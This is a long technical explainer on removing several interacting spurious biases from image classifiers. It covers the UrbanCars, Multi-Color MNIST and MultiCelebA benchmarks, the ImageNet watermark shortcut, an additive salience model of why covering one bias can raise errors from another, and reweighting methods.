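# Removing several interacting biases from a machine-learning model

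## Several biases in one dataset: terms, group sizes and measures

An image classifier learns to sort pictures into categories from labelled examples. Training favours any rule that gets the labels right, even if it doesn't use the evidence the designers intended. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2023) cites networks that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays, whose accuracy fell sharply without incidental marks such as hospital tags. Most research on removing such dependence, usually called debiasing, has assumed that a dataset contains one misleading cue. Ordinary pictures contain several, and a method that stops a network from relying on one may leave its reliance on the others unchanged or increase it.

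The same paper introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying this under controlled conditions. Every image shows a car in the centre, a natural scene behind it and some object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (such as trucks and vans). In the training images, the background matches the car 95% of the time, so most urban cars appear in front of an alley or a crosswalk and most country cars on a forest or field road. The object also matches the car 95% of the time, so an urban car is usually next to a fireplug or a stop sign, and a country car next to a cow or a horse. In the validation and test images, each match holds only half the time, so neither the background nor the object helps identify the type of car.

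In this example, the shape of the car is the *core feature*, the evidence the designers want the model to use. Background and object are *bias attributes*, or biases for short. Each has a *spurious correlation* with the label, a statistical link that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. A network that predicts "country" because it has detected a cow has learned a *shortcut*, a decision rule that uses a bias attribute in place of the core feature.

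An image is *bias-aligned* when its bias attribute has the usual value for its label and *bias-conflicting* when it does not. With two biases an image can be both at once. A truck in an alley with a cow beside it conflicts on the background and aligns on the object. Images with the same pattern form a *group*, so UrbanCars has four groups, or eight if one also splits them by label. The one that causes the most trouble is the *both-conflicting group*, for example sedans on a forest road next to a cow. (Papers vary in their wording. Some write "common" and "uncommon", or "guiding", where others write "aligned" and "conflicting".)

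*Standard training*, which the papers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), means minimising the average loss over the training set with no attempt at debiasing. The *Whac-A-Mole effect*, named after the arcade game, occurs when a remedy for one bias increases the model's reliance on another bias or the errors that bias causes. The *coverage* of a remedy is the set of biases it acts on, out of those the model could use. For example, a method that relies on labels, and has them only for the background, covers the background but not the cow.

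### How small the groups get

In UrbanCars, the label *y*, the background *b* and the object *c* are each either urban or country. P(b = y | y) and P(c = y | y) are both set to 0.95, and the two biases are independent given the label, so P(b, c | y) = P(b | y) × P(c | y). Images aligned on both biases therefore make up 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the training set. Those that conflict only on the background make up 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%, and those that conflict only on the object make up another 4.75%. Images that conflict on both make up 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one in 400.

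With *k* independent biases of the same strength, the share of images that conflict with all of them is 0.05 to the power *k*. For three biases that is 0.0125%, or one image in 8,000. For seven it is about one in 1.28 billion, so the two-billion-image version of LAION, a web-scraped dataset that researchers use to train large image models, would contain one or two on average. Trying to fix a model by giving these images more weight soon becomes impossible as the number of biases grows, because the dataset is likely to contain none.

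As the number of biases grows, images that conflict with *at least one* bias become more common. With *k* biases, their share is 1 minus 0.95 to the power *k*, which is 9.75% for two biases, 14% for three and 30% for seven. The dataset therefore still contains evidence against each shortcut, but that evidence is spread over more groups (128 for seven two-valued biases), and in nearly all of them other biases still hold.

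This arithmetic depends on the two biases being independent. Without that assumption, two biases of 95% each are compatible with any both-conflicting share between 0 and 5%. At 0%, the unusual backgrounds and the unusual objects never coincide, so the training set has no both-conflicting images. At 5%, they always coincide, so no image separates one bias from the other and the two are in practice a single bias. Measuring the strength of each correlation separately in a real dataset is therefore not enough to determine the group sizes, which requires counting the combinations.

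### Three benchmarks

Each UrbanCars image is a composite of a car from the Stanford Cars dataset and an everyday object from LVIS, both pasted onto a background scene from Places. This gives exact control over the proportion of images with each combination of car, object and background, but the images are not real photographs.

Multi-Color MNIST is older and simpler. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, built it from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by giving each image a background with one colour on the left and another on the right. Each of the ten digits has a usual left colour and a usual right colour. The two correlations deliberately differ in strength. In the version that later papers mostly use, the left colour matches the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. If the two colours vary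 independently, the both-conflicting group is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of the data, or one image in 2,000. The unequal strengths show whether a method deals with the stronger bias but overlooks the weaker. The task is unrealistic, but *Bias In, Bias Out?* (de Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as its test for multiple biases.

MultiCelebA, from *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024), is a subset of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 annotated attributes per face. The task is to predict whether a face has high cheekbones, and the biases are gender and age as the annotators perceived them. Kim, Kang and colleagues altered no photographs but discarded some until 95.3% of those left were aligned on gender and the same share on age, with high cheekbones usual for female and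 young faces and low cheekbones for male and old ones. The proportions are therefore as artificial as those in UrbanCars.

Of the 66,952 training images, 60,802 align on both biases, 3,000 conflict on age alone, 3,000 conflict on gender alone, and 150, a fraction of a percent, conflict on both. If the two conflicts were independent, 148 images would be expected to have both. By label, the 150 are 110 older men with high cheekbones and 40 young women with low ones. A network can learn that a young woman can have low cheekbones only from those 40 images or from the partly conflicting groups.

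Kim and colleagues also checked that a network would learn the biases in their dataset. They trained one only on images where cheekbones, gender and age all agreed, so that each of the three predicted the label perfectly. The network predicted gender and age better than cheekbones. This check belongs in any benchmark of this kind, because a correlation in the data does no harm if the network would not have used it.

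### Accuracy measures

*In-distribution accuracy* is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training set. It estimates how well the model will do on new data that resembles the training data. For UrbanCars, Li, Evtimov and colleagues report 97.6% after standard training of a ResNet-50, a common image network, which would suggest the problem is solved if this were the only measure.

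They then define three gaps, each a drop from in-distribution accuracy. The background gap is the drop to the group that conflicts on the background but aligns on the object. The object gap is the drop to the group that conflicts on the object but aligns on the background, and the gap for both is the drop to the group that conflicts on both. After standard training the three gaps are 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points. Subtracting them from in-distribution accuracy gives group accuracies of 82.3%, 86.4% and 28.4%, and the group weights then imply an accuracy of about 99.2% for the fully aligned group.

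The both-conflicting group makes up 0.25% of the training distribution, so getting every image in it wrong would lower in-distribution accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. The network's 28.4% accuracy on the group lowers it by 0.18 points. Random guessing would get half of these images right, but the network is applying rules that give the wrong answer on exactly these images. The same thing happens on real photographs. Kim and colleagues report 19.0% accuracy in the both-conflicting group of MultiCelebA after standard training, against 98.2% in the fully aligned group.

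A conflicting background lowers accuracy by 15.3 points and a conflicting object by 11.2, but the two together lower it by 69.2, far more than the sum. When only one conflicts with the label, the other still favours the right answer and compensates. An auditor who varied only the backgrounds would therefore report a moderate weakness and miss the much larger drop when both change.

Two other measures are common. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group, and it was the usual measure when benchmarks had a single bias. *Unbiased accuracy* is the unweighted average of the group accuracies, which is about 74% for UrbanCars after standard training. Both are sensitive to failures that in-distribution accuracy hides. With two biases, though, both can fail to show what a debiasing method has done, as results on Multi-Color MNIST illustrate.

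The method is Learning from Failure (Nam et al., 2020), which gives extra weight to examples on which a deliberately biased companion network performs poorly. The accuracies below, in percent, come from Li, Hoogs and Xu. The training shares are calculated assuming that the two colours are independent.

| Left colour | Right colour | Share of training set | Standard training | Learning from Failure |
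|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 94.05 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| aligned | conflicting | 4.95 | 97.1 | 4.7 |
| conflicting | aligned | 0.95 | 27.5 | 98.6 |
| conflicting | conflicting | 0.05 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Unbiased accuracy | | | 57.4 | 52.0 |

After standard training, the network depends mainly on the left colour, the stronger of the two biases. Learning from Failure removes that dependence almost completely but makes the network depend on the right colour instead. Accuracy rises from 27.5% to 98.6% where only the left colour conflicts, but falls from 97.1% to 4.7% where only the right colour conflicts.

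Neither worst-group accuracy nor unbiased accuracy shows that the network has exchanged one bias for the other. Worst-group accuracy falls from 5.2% to 4.7% and unbiased accuracy from 57.4% to 52.0%. Judged by these figures alone, the method would appear to have had little effect and made the network slightly worse. A network that scored 52% in all four groups would have the same unbiased accuracy but a completely different fault. UrbanCars-style gaps, weighted by the shares in the table, show the exchange clearly. The left-colour gap falls from 71.6 points to slightly below zero, while the right-colour gap rises from 2.0 to 90.1.

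Li, Evtimov and colleagues object to worst-group accuracy on similar grounds. With two biases, the worst group is nearly always the one in which both conflict with the label, so the measure doesn't show the effect of each bias separately. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. Kim and colleagues put both labels into the same group, whereas the older convention also splits groups by label. A combined group with 28% accuracy can consist of one half at 10% and another at 46%.

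Gaps can also mislead, because they are measured from in-distribution accuracy and can shrink when that accuracy falls. Subsampling, one method for reducing bias, discards training images until all groups are equally large. On UrbanCars, its gap for both biases is 6.3 points, compared with 13.4 points for a method that keeps all the images and gives rare groups more weight. But subsampling's in-distribution accuracy is only 71.1%, compared with 93.4% for the weighting method. On images that conflict with both biases, subsampling is 64.8% accurate and the weighting method 80.0%, so the weighting method is the better choice for such images despite its larger gap.

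It is safest to report the accuracy of every group, which takes only four numbers when there are two biases. This also exposes errors. For standard training on MultiCelebA, Kim and colleagues report an unbiased accuracy of 63.8%, but the four group accuracies in the same row (98.2, 89.2, 58.2 and 19.0) average 66.2%.

A bigger worry is that baseline accuracy differs from paper to paper. On Multi-Color MNIST, Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) report 57.4% unbiased accuracy for standard training, and De Moura Matos and colleagues report a similar 58.2%. Kim and colleagues report 74.2%, mostly because their network reaches 79.5% where only the left colour conflicts. They compare this with results for earlier debiasing methods copied from the 2022 paper. The best of those methods reached 72.0%, almost fifteen points above its own baseline but below Kim and colleagues' baseline. Differences between methods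 are therefore informative mainly when the same people ran both with the same set-up.

All of these measures except in-distribution accuracy also require test data with labelled bias attributes and enough images in each group, so they cannot be computed for a bias that nobody has identified.

### Several shortcuts in data that nobody rigged

In each of these benchmarks, the builders set the correlations by hand. The best evidence that multiple shortcuts also arise without such design comes from ImageNet, the collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories used to train a generation of vision models. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many training images in the "carton" category have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. Sellers presumably put the marks on their product photographs, so the correlation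 was already in the pictures when they were collected. None of the carton images in the validation set has the mark, and a ResNet-50 classifies 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all categories.

ImageNet-W tests whether the watermark is to blame. It consists of the ImageNet validation images with a transparent watermark over the centre of each, repeating the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. Adding the watermark lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 categories by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. On average, across the models in the paper's main comparison, which differ in architecture, training data and training method, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7.

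The rise in accuracy on cartons is stronger evidence than the overall drop. A mark across the middle of a picture covers part of the object, so some of the drop may come from obstruction rather than any link to cartons. Obstruction cannot explain why cartons become easier to recognise. The mark's wording also differs from that of the marks in the training images, so the presence of a watermark seems to matter more than its text.

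Larger networks and bigger training sets weakened the effect without removing it. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions, can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet. It still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, depending on the version. Carton pictures in LAION, the training data for some of these versions, also have watermarks. But the evidence for CLIP is weaker than for the ResNet. ImageNet has 50 validation images per category, so a 12-point gain is six pictures. And for the version trained on OpenAI's own data, the probability the model gave to "carton" on carton images rose by less than 2 points on average, compared with 12 to 14 for the LAION versions.

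Besides the watermark, the paper measures two shortcuts that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet models, texture and background. It uses the same ResNet-50, with its last layer retrained. Accuracy falls by 69 points when a style-transfer program replaces the textures in the images, by 56 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects, and by 5 when the background comes from a random category. The carton gain is 30 points for the retrained network, compared with 40 for the original. These numbers are not a reliable ranking of the shortcuts, because a repainted photograph is harder to recognise for several reasons. They do show that one network, trained in the ordinary way on data collected for another purpose, relies on at least three shortcuts.

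The list is probably not complete. The carton watermark was found by hand, as *SLANT* (2024), a paper on searching semi-automatically for misleading logos, points out. Bykov and colleagues followed it up by examining how marks in Arabic, Latin and Hindi script influence other ImageNet categories. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports another kind of shortcut, which a person looking at the pictures would hardly notice. For some categories, networks depend on particular spatial frequencies (patterns of a certain fineness). They do better on these categories than on others in ordinary tests and on corrupted images, but worse on renditions, where the original texture is missing. Such a shortcut can go undetected until the test images change in a way that exposes it. *MiMu* (2025), a study of multiple shortcuts in transformers, accordingly trains on natural images and manipulates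 only the test sets, adding copyright notices and web addresses as watermarks.

It is not known whether vision models from 2025 and 2026 would still mistake a watermark for a carton, because the closest recent tests use older networks. *From What to How* (2025) examined several sizes of CLIP on ImageNet categories and found more than 220 failure cases, including spurious visual correlations and confusion over writing in the image. CLIP resisted the spurious correlations better than simple classifiers trained on the same categories, and larger versions did better than smaller ones, but it handled the writing much worse. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adapted ImageNet-W for CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, which all date from before 2025, to compare methods for erasing a concept from a network's internal representation of an image. It was not designed to test whether current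 models still rely on the watermark.

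## Why removing one bias can increase errors caused by another

On Multi-Color MNIST, Learning from Failure made the network rely on the right colour instead of the left. Saying that the two biases "interact" can mean three different things.

*Substitution* is a property of the network's decisions. Two biases point to the same answer, so one can make up for the other when the other is missing or misleading. *Correlation between biases* is a property of the data. Unusual backgrounds and unusual objects appear together more or less often than they would if they were independent. A *joint effect greater than the sum* is a property of the errors. On UrbanCars, for example, two conflicts together reduce accuracy by far more than the sum of their separate effects.

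These need not occur together. The two biases in the UrbanCars dataset are independent given the label by design, yet a network trained on it shows both substitution and a large joint effect. Substitution alone is enough to make a remedy for one bias increase the errors caused by another.

### The additive rule

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out when removing one bias increases errors caused by another in a simplified model. Each example has one of two equally common labels, one core feature and any number of biases. The core feature and each bias are single numbers whose signs either agree or disagree with the label. The core feature agrees with probability *p* and bias *j* with probability ρ*ⱼ*, independently once the label is fixed. The classifier predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers. *Covering* a bias in this model means replacing its value in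 every training example with the result of a coin toss, so that it carries no information about the label.

The *salience* of a feature is the size of its contribution to the total. For logistic regression with unlimited data, it equals the log-odds that the feature agrees with the label, which is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for the core feature. A feature that agrees half the time has a salience of 0, one that agrees 90% of the time 2.20, and one that agrees 95% of the time 2.94. This is because, by Bayes' theorem, features that are independent given the label each add or subtract their own log-odds, and logistic regression can represent that sum exactly. The scale of a feature's input values doesn't affect its salience, because the weight adjusts for it.

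Each group then has a margin:

margin = core salience + saliences of uncovered aligned biases − saliences of uncovered conflicting biases

The classifier labels the group correctly if and only if the margin is above zero. Covered biases do not affect the margin. This rule applies only to examples whose core feature points to the correct label, so it does not apply to a sedan that looks like a truck.

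Alavi proves the same rule for training data without noise, in which the core feature and all uncovered biases agree with the label in every example. Gradient descent then moves towards the classifier that separates the two classes by the widest margin, and a feature's salience is its squared size instead of its log-odds. This classifier still gives weight to the biases, even though the core feature alone is enough to predict every training label.

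### A worked example

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and each of two bias features agrees with it 95% of the time.

| Group | Standard training | Bias 2 covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned on both | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Conflicts on bias 1 only | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Conflicts on bias 2 only | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Conflicts on both | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

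In the group where only bias 1 points to the wrong label, the two biases cancel out after standard training, so the core feature determines the prediction. Removing bias 2 leaves nothing to offset bias 1, whose contribution of 2.94 toward the wrong label outweighs the core feature's 2.20. The classifier's probability for the right label then falls from 90% to 32%, and its correct predictions become wrong.

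In this model, removing the other bias leaves the weight on bias 1 unchanged. Errors from bias 1 increase because the classifier has lost the cue that used to compensate for it. An auditor who saw this increase might wrongly conclude that the classifier now relies more heavily on bias 1.

The worst margin nevertheless improves at each step, from −3.69 to −0.75 to 2.20. The worst group always conflicts with every uncovered bias, so covering another one can only remove a term that counts against it. A group aligned on the newly covered bias loses a term that counted in its favour, and it changes from right to wrong exactly when its old margin was positive but no larger than that bias's salience.

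Accuracy reflects only part of this effect because it depends on whether each margin is above zero, not on its size. After covering bias 2, worst-group accuracy is still zero, and two groups fail instead of one. Those two groups make up 5% of the training distribution, compared with 0.25% for the both-conflicting group alone. Including examples whose core feature misleads, in-distribution accuracy falls from 98.8% to 95% after covering bias 2, and to 90% after covering both biases. Stopping after bias 2 therefore lowers accuracy by almost four points without improving the usual measures.

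A weaker remedy can look safer. If the coin toss replaces bias 2 in only half of the training examples, the bias still agrees with the label 72.5% of the time and keeps a salience of 0.97. The group that conflicts only on bias 1 then has a margin of 0.22, so the model still classifies it correctly, but the margin of the group that conflicts on both biases improves only to −1.72. Similarly, in Alavi's simulations with three biases, 98.4% of the predicted drops from right to wrong occurred when the remedy acted on every training example, compared with 35% when it acted on half.

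### When it is enough to cover some of the biases

The model classifies every group correctly if and only if the salience of the core feature exceeds the summed saliences of all uncovered biases. In the example above, covering one bias would be enough if the core feature agreed with the label 96% of the time, because its salience would be 3.18 and that of the remaining bias 2.94. With neither bias covered, the core feature would have to agree with the label more than 99.7% of the time.

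The smallest sufficient set of biases to remove is found by adding biases in order of salience, strongest first, until the remaining ones no longer outweigh the core feature. In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time (salience 1.39), and three biases agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time (2.94, 1.99 and 0.41). Removing only the strongest bias makes the model misclassify two groups it had classified correctly, both of which conflict with the 88% bias. Removing the two strongest makes it classify every group correctly, even with the 60% bias still present.

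Alavi credits the idea that a sufficient set will do to Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification and Removal*. The additive rule adds an exact threshold for classification. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) had earlier discouraged the use of specific shortcuts in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They used extra labels during training to enforce the independences implied by a causal diagram of the data.

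The threshold is hard to apply outside a benchmark because the sum includes all uncovered biases, including any that nobody has found. A calculation based on the known ones can show that coverage is insufficient but not that it is sufficient.

### Four biases on cats and dogs

Deep networks are nonlinear and real core features are not single numbers, so the rule needs testing. Alavi trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, after adding four artificial biases: a patch in one corner, a colour tint, a coloured border and a faint striped pattern. Each bias agreed with the label in 95% of training images. The experiment included every combination of the 16 possible sets of biases to cover and the 16 groups, with five training runs per set.

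That gives 512 cases in which covering one more bias could change a group's accuracy. Accuracy changed significantly in 371 of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction, down if the group was aligned on the newly covered bias and up if it conflicted. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups that were aligned on the newly covered bias but conflicted on another that was still uncovered. The middle column of the worked example shows this situation.

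Groups with no uncovered conflicts left lost 8.5 points of accuracy on average, although the rule predicted no change because their margin should stay positive whatever happens to the aligned biases. Most of the loss came from covering the last remaining bias, which lowered accuracy by 24.5 points, compared with 1.8 in the other cases. This happened because the networks could classify only about 73% of images correctly from the animal, the core feature, alone, and the aligned biases had been producing the right answer on many of the others. The rule doesn't account for those images because it assumes that the core feature favors the correct answer.

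This failure also makes the 97.6% score seem somewhat too high. It includes as correct predictions all drops in groups that were aligned on the newly covered bias, even if the rule predicted no change. About 45 of the 371 significant changes are such drops, and counting them as failures lowers the score to about 85%.

The rule did better on worst-group accuracy. After standard training, each bias outweighed the animal in the network's decisions, so under the rule only covering all four biases should have worked. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with no biases covered, 0.1% with one, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. In-distribution accuracy fell from 99.2% with none covered to 73.0% with all four. In a few cases, covering one more bias lowered worst-group accuracy by less than a percentage point, but the worst group's average margin rose at every step.

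The same networks also help to explain joint effects. Alavi measured how much each bias alone shifted the network's output for each image, then added these shifts to predict accuracy in groups with two or more conflicts. The predictions were off by 1.0 point on average. So the biases' effects on the output mostly just added together, and the joint effect on accuracy came from the cut-off at zero, where the network's answer changes. One conflict may move an image's output close to zero without changing the answer, and a second then moves it past zero. The large joint effect on UrbanCars could therefore occur without the network learning anything special about the combination of background and object, though nobody has run this check on UrbanCars.

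The logistic version of the rule keeps saliences fixed, so it cannot explain what happened in one training run. After standard training, the network almost ignored the striped pattern. Randomising the stripes changed its output by only 0.08 on average, so anyone auditing it then would have judged the stripes harmless. After retraining with the other three biases covered, the same test changed the output by 2.97.

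### Two biases on photographs of birds

Alavi's second test uses a variant of Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling water birds from land birds. Each image combines a photograph of a bird with a photograph of a water or land background, which is the misleading cue. The variant adds a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark as a second bias. In training, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. The network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

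| Group | Standard training | Background covered | Watermark covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned on both | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Only background conflicts | 91.9 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 98.6 |
| Only watermark conflicts | 97.3 | 93.5 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Both conflict | 66.5 | 93.5 | 85.8 | 98.3 |

Covering the background lowers accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark conflicts, and covering the watermark lowers it by 5.7 points where only the background conflicts. Accuracy on images where both conflict improves at every step, and it improves more from covering the background, the more salient bias, as the rule would suggest. CLIP showed the same pattern whether Alavi retrained the whole model or trained only a new final layer. In the second case, covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 84.2% on images where only the background conflicted.

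These results confirm the direction of the changes but not their size. With the average saliences measured in the ResNet-50, the core feature (about 4.7) outweighs both biases together (about 3.5), so the rule predicts that the model classifies every group correctly throughout. The changes come from a minority of difficult birds whose saliences differ from these averages.

The measured salience of each bias also rose after the other was covered, from 2.6 to 3.3 for the watermark and from 4.4 to 5.0 for the background. This does not by itself show that the network relied more on either bias, because its outputs became larger in general. In the one run with a full published log, covering the background raised the average effect of changing the watermark by 9%, from 1.54 to 1.68, and the average effect of swapping the bird for one of the other class by 33%, from 9.39 to 12.51. The watermark's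 effect therefore shrank relative to the bird's, even though the watermark caused more errors.

### Biases that occur together

Both the rule and these experiments assume that the biases are independent given the label. This is nearly true of MultiCelebA but may be far from true of other datasets. In the extreme case, two biases always occur together.

Suppose that every UrbanCars image with an urban background also had an urban object, and every image with a country background also had a country object. The background and object would each still match the car 95% of the time, but the object would add no information beyond the background. The best classifier would give the two a total salience of 2.94, and the data would not determine how to divide it between them. The table shows the margins for three possible divisions, again with a core salience of 2.20.

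| Salience of background | Salience of object | Both aligned | Both conflict | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0 | 5.14 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 5.14 |
| 0 | 2.94 | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 5.14 | −0.75 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The training data contain only the groups in the "both aligned" and "both conflict" columns, where the three classifiers are identical. The classifiers differ in the last two columns, which have no training images, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Alavi's proof that logistic regression has a single best solution does not apply here, because moving weight from the background to the object does not change the prediction on any training image. A preference for small weights would favour the even split, but that preference comes from the training method, not the data.

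Separating the two biases requires images in which only one of them changes, obtained from another source or by editing. Even with such images, acting on one bias can do harm. If a remedy randomises only the object, the background becomes the only informative bias and receives the full weight of 2.94. For a classifier that started with the even split, this doubles the weight on the background, and the margin on images where only the background conflicts falls from 2.20 to −0.75. The errors are the same as in the worked example, but here the classifier's reliance on the remaining bias has actually increased.

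Most real pairs of biases would lie between independence and perfect co-occurrence, where the log-odds calculation also applies. If two 95% biases both conflict in 2% of images, rather than the 0.25% expected under independence, each has a salience of 1.91 in the best classifier because it partly repeats the other. Covering one raises the other's salience to 2.94. This increase is larger when the biases overlap more in the data.

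Alavi also proves a more basic limit, which concerns the core feature and a single bias. If an image shows an urban car against a country background, the correct label is "urban" if the car defines the label and "country" if the background does. Any classifier is right under exactly one of these definitions, so its accuracies on such conflicting images under the two definitions always add up to 100%. The same training distribution is compatible with both definitions, so the choice of core feature has to come from outside the data.

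### The same shift of weight in regression

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) showed that deleting one bias can shift weight to a remaining one. They studied linear regression with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

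In the paper's two-bias case, the only training example has a target of 2. One core feature and both biases equal 1, and two other core features equal 0. The smallest weights that add up to 2 are 2/3 on each of the three inputs that equal 1. Removing the second bias leaves only two such inputs, so the weight on each rises to 1. This makes the prediction more sensitive to changes in the first bias.

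The effect on accuracy depends on the group. In this example the biases are combinations of the core features, so a model that uses them implicitly assigns weights to the two core features that never appeared in training. The true weight of both is 2. With both biases, the model gives each feature a weight of −2. Without the second bias, it gives the first a weight of −3 and the second a weight of 0. Errors therefore grow for examples that vary mainly in the first feature and shrink for examples that vary mainly in the second.

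In Khani and Liang's general formula, the weight on each bias is what it would be alone, minus an amount that depends on how much it overlaps with the other biases in the training data. If two biases don't overlap, deleting one leaves the weight on the other unchanged, which agrees with the logistic calculation. This change in weight doesn't depend on noise or unreliable labels, since their setting includes neither.

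A similar experiment on CelebA used a small network that took a celebrity's photograph, with hair colour and earrings as two additional inputs, and predicted whether the celebrity was wearing lipstick. Removing the hair-colour input lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with earrings but no lipstick, already the worst group. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 83.5%. (The results table lists a necklace instead of earrings, but its figures match those of the earrings model elsewhere in the paper.) The effect is in the predicted direction but small, and the networks were trained on only 1,000 labelled photographs.

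### What makes a bias salient

Salience depends only on how reliably a bias agrees with the label in the logistic model, and only on the size of the feature in the noise-free model. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) reach a similar additive comparison in which both matter, for the first moments of training in an idealised, extremely wide network. Each bias contributes its strength (how strongly the network responds to it) multiplied by 2α − 1, where α is the share of training images in which the bias agrees with the label. This factor is 0.9 for a bias that agrees 95% of the time and 0 for one that agrees half the time. An image's margin initially falls if and only if the total for its conflicting biases exceeds the core feature's strength plus the total for its aligned biases.

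Fazla and Hashemi's formula shows what would happen if one of several biases were removed, although they don't consider this case. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1 and two 95% biases have a strength of 2 each. For an image that conflicts only on bias 1, the total is 1 + 1.8 − 1.8 = 1, so the margin starts to rise. If bias 2 no longer predicts the label, the total is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the margin starts to fall. These totals give only the initial direction of learning, which later training can reverse. The analysis also assumes that the biases are independent, and the paper has no experiment with several biases.

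The cat and dog results suggest that reliability alone is not enough to predict salience in a real network. All four biases agreed with the label 95% of the time, so the log-odds formula gives each a salience of 2.94. After standard training, their measured saliences averaged 7.5 for the patch and 7.4 for the border, but only 3.6 each for the tint and the stripes. Correlations with the label would have ranked these four as equal, so anyone choosing which biases to cover first has to change each one in test images and measure the effect on the network's output.

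## Reweighting and balancing when the biases are labelled

If every training image has labels for its bias attributes, the most direct remedy is to make all groups count equally. In a balanced dataset, each bias agrees with the label half the time, so its log-odds and its salience in the additive model fall to zero. Several methods aim for this balance, and they differ mainly in how they handle the few images in the rarest groups.

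### How the methods work

*Inverse-frequency weighting*, or upweighting, multiplies the loss on each training image by a weight that is larger for smaller groups. Kim and colleagues use the size of the training set divided by the size of the image's group, so every group has the same total weight. For a single bias, De Moura Matos and colleagues use weights proportional to 1/ρ for aligned images and 1/(1 − ρ) for conflicting ones, where ρ is the share of aligned images. *Upsampling* leaves the loss unchanged and draws images from small groups more often. The average gradient is the same, but upsampling takes many ordinary steps on rare images instead of a few very large ones.

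*Subsampling*, as already mentioned, cuts every group to the size of the smallest.

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. All groups start with equal weights. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL), where L is the group's current training loss and η is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the network on the weighted loss. With a step size of 0.01, if one group's loss stays 1.9 above another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of about 6.7 in 100 steps.

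*Domain-independent training* gives the network a separate final layer for each combination of bias values, called a domain, on top of shared features, instead of reweighting the data. UrbanCars has four domains, from country background with country object to urban background with urban object. Of these final layers, a training image updates only the one for its own domain. At test time the network adds up the outputs of all four, so it needs no bias labels for new images.

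Background type and object type are constant within a domain, so they can't help distinguish urban cars from country cars there. But the domain with a country background and a country object contains 361 country cars for every urban one, so its final layer learns an offset of ln 361 (5.89 in log-odds) toward "country". The fully urban domain produces an equal offset toward "urban". The two mixed domains contain as many urban cars as country cars and produce no offset. The offsets cancel when the network adds the four outputs.

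*Last-layer retraining*, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), takes a network trained in the standard way, freezes all but the final layer, and trains a new final layer on a small balanced set. The method assumes that the frozen features already include the core feature and that only the weights on them are wrong.

### What each extra bias costs in data

Large weights make training noisier, and the *effective sample size* measures by how much. Suppose the losses on *n* images vary independently with the same variance σ². A weighted average of them has variance σ² × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)², while a plain average over *m* images has variance σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

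*m* = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Now let there be *G* groups with shares *p*, and give each image the weight 1/*p*. Each group adds *np* × 1/*p* = *n* to the sum of the weights, which makes *nG* in total. It adds *np* × 1/*p*² = *n*/*p* to the sum of their squares. The effective share of the data is therefore

*m*/*n* = *G*² / Σ(1/*p*)

For one 95% bias, the effective share is 4 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.05) = 0.19. With *k* independent biases, each group's share is a product of *k* factors, so Σ(1/*p*) is a product of *k* identical factors and the effective share is 0.19ᵏ. Subsampling keeps 2ᵏ groups, each with a share of 0.05ᵏ, for a total of 0.1ᵏ.

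| Biases | Weight of rarest group relative to commonest | Effective share after weighting | Share kept by subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 361 | 3.6% | 1% |
| 3 | 6,859 | 0.69% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 130,321 | 0.13% | 0.01% |

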